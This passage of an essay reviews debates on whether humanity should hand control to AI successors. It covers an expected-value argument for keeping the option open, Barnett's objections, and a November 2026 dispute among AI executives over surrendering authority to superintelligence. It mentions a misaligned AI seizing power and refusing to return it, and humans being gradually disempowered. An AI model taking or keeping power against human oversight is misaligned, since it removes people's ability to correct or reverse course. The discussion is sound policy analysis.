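One reader replied to Barnett that even a total utilitarian who thinks alignment is neutral should support it, because it preserves the choice between the two outcomes. People who learn that misaligned AIs would have wonderful lives can still let such AIs spread through space, but they can't undo a takeover that has already happened.

Suppose AI successors are equally likely to create a future worth 100 or one worth nothing, while a future that people control is worth 40. Handing over control immediately has an expected value of 50. If people first find out what the successors are like, and keep control unless they are good, the expected value rises to 70.

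But people might not hand over control even when they should. If they would do so only one time in ten, keeping control is worth 43, less than handing it over at once. With these numbers, the option is worth keeping only if they would hand over to good successors at least a third of the time. Another participant in the discussion made the general point that the option has value only to someone who expects humanity to make reasonable choices.

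Barnett answered that the argument arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. He does not regard delay as neutral, because people now alive will lose control in any case, either to AIs or to the next generation of humans. This is a fair objection to assuming that human control has no downsides, but human control would still be easier to reverse. Future humans could decide to create AI successors, while a misaligned AI would have no reason to hand power back. People would also lose the ability to change course if they used an aligned AI to make their present values permanent. Another reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that if people had done this 200 years ago, there might still be slavery.

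### The dispute of November 2026

In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people agreed because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he urged the audience to reject the consensus, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and described its views as his own, not necessarily OpenAI's.

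On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

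The report also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks, which were narrower than the view it described among employees. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at rival companies rejected a general handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Castro reported in Newsweek that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk predicted that humans would become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, though he did not recommend this outcome. He has backed technology to enhance the human brain so that people could keep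 an advantage.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposed letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do things such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug from start to finish. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including the autonomous development of more powerful systems. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits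 Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. Axios stood by its report.

In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company did not.

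None of these executives argued for letting AI govern. They disagreed more about whether their rivals' products and plans matched what those rivals said. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks may also be hard to maintain. If AI systems ran enough of finance, science and public administration, people might keep every formal power and still not understand what they were deciding. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore". In this way, humanity could suffer what Bales calls disenfranchisement without any AI seizing power.

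OpenAI's statement, taken literally, implies that a world without superintelligence is better than even an excellent future that people do not control. That makes sense if control matters for its own sake, or if nobody can tell in advance whether an AI-run future would be excellent. Teslo quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who made a different comparison. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but he thought this would be much better than everyone dying.

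OpenAI's proposed limits would work mainly by reducing an AI's chance of a successful takeover, so they could help even if nobody knew how to give it the right values. They would do less to stop people from handing over decisions one at a time, as Bob did.
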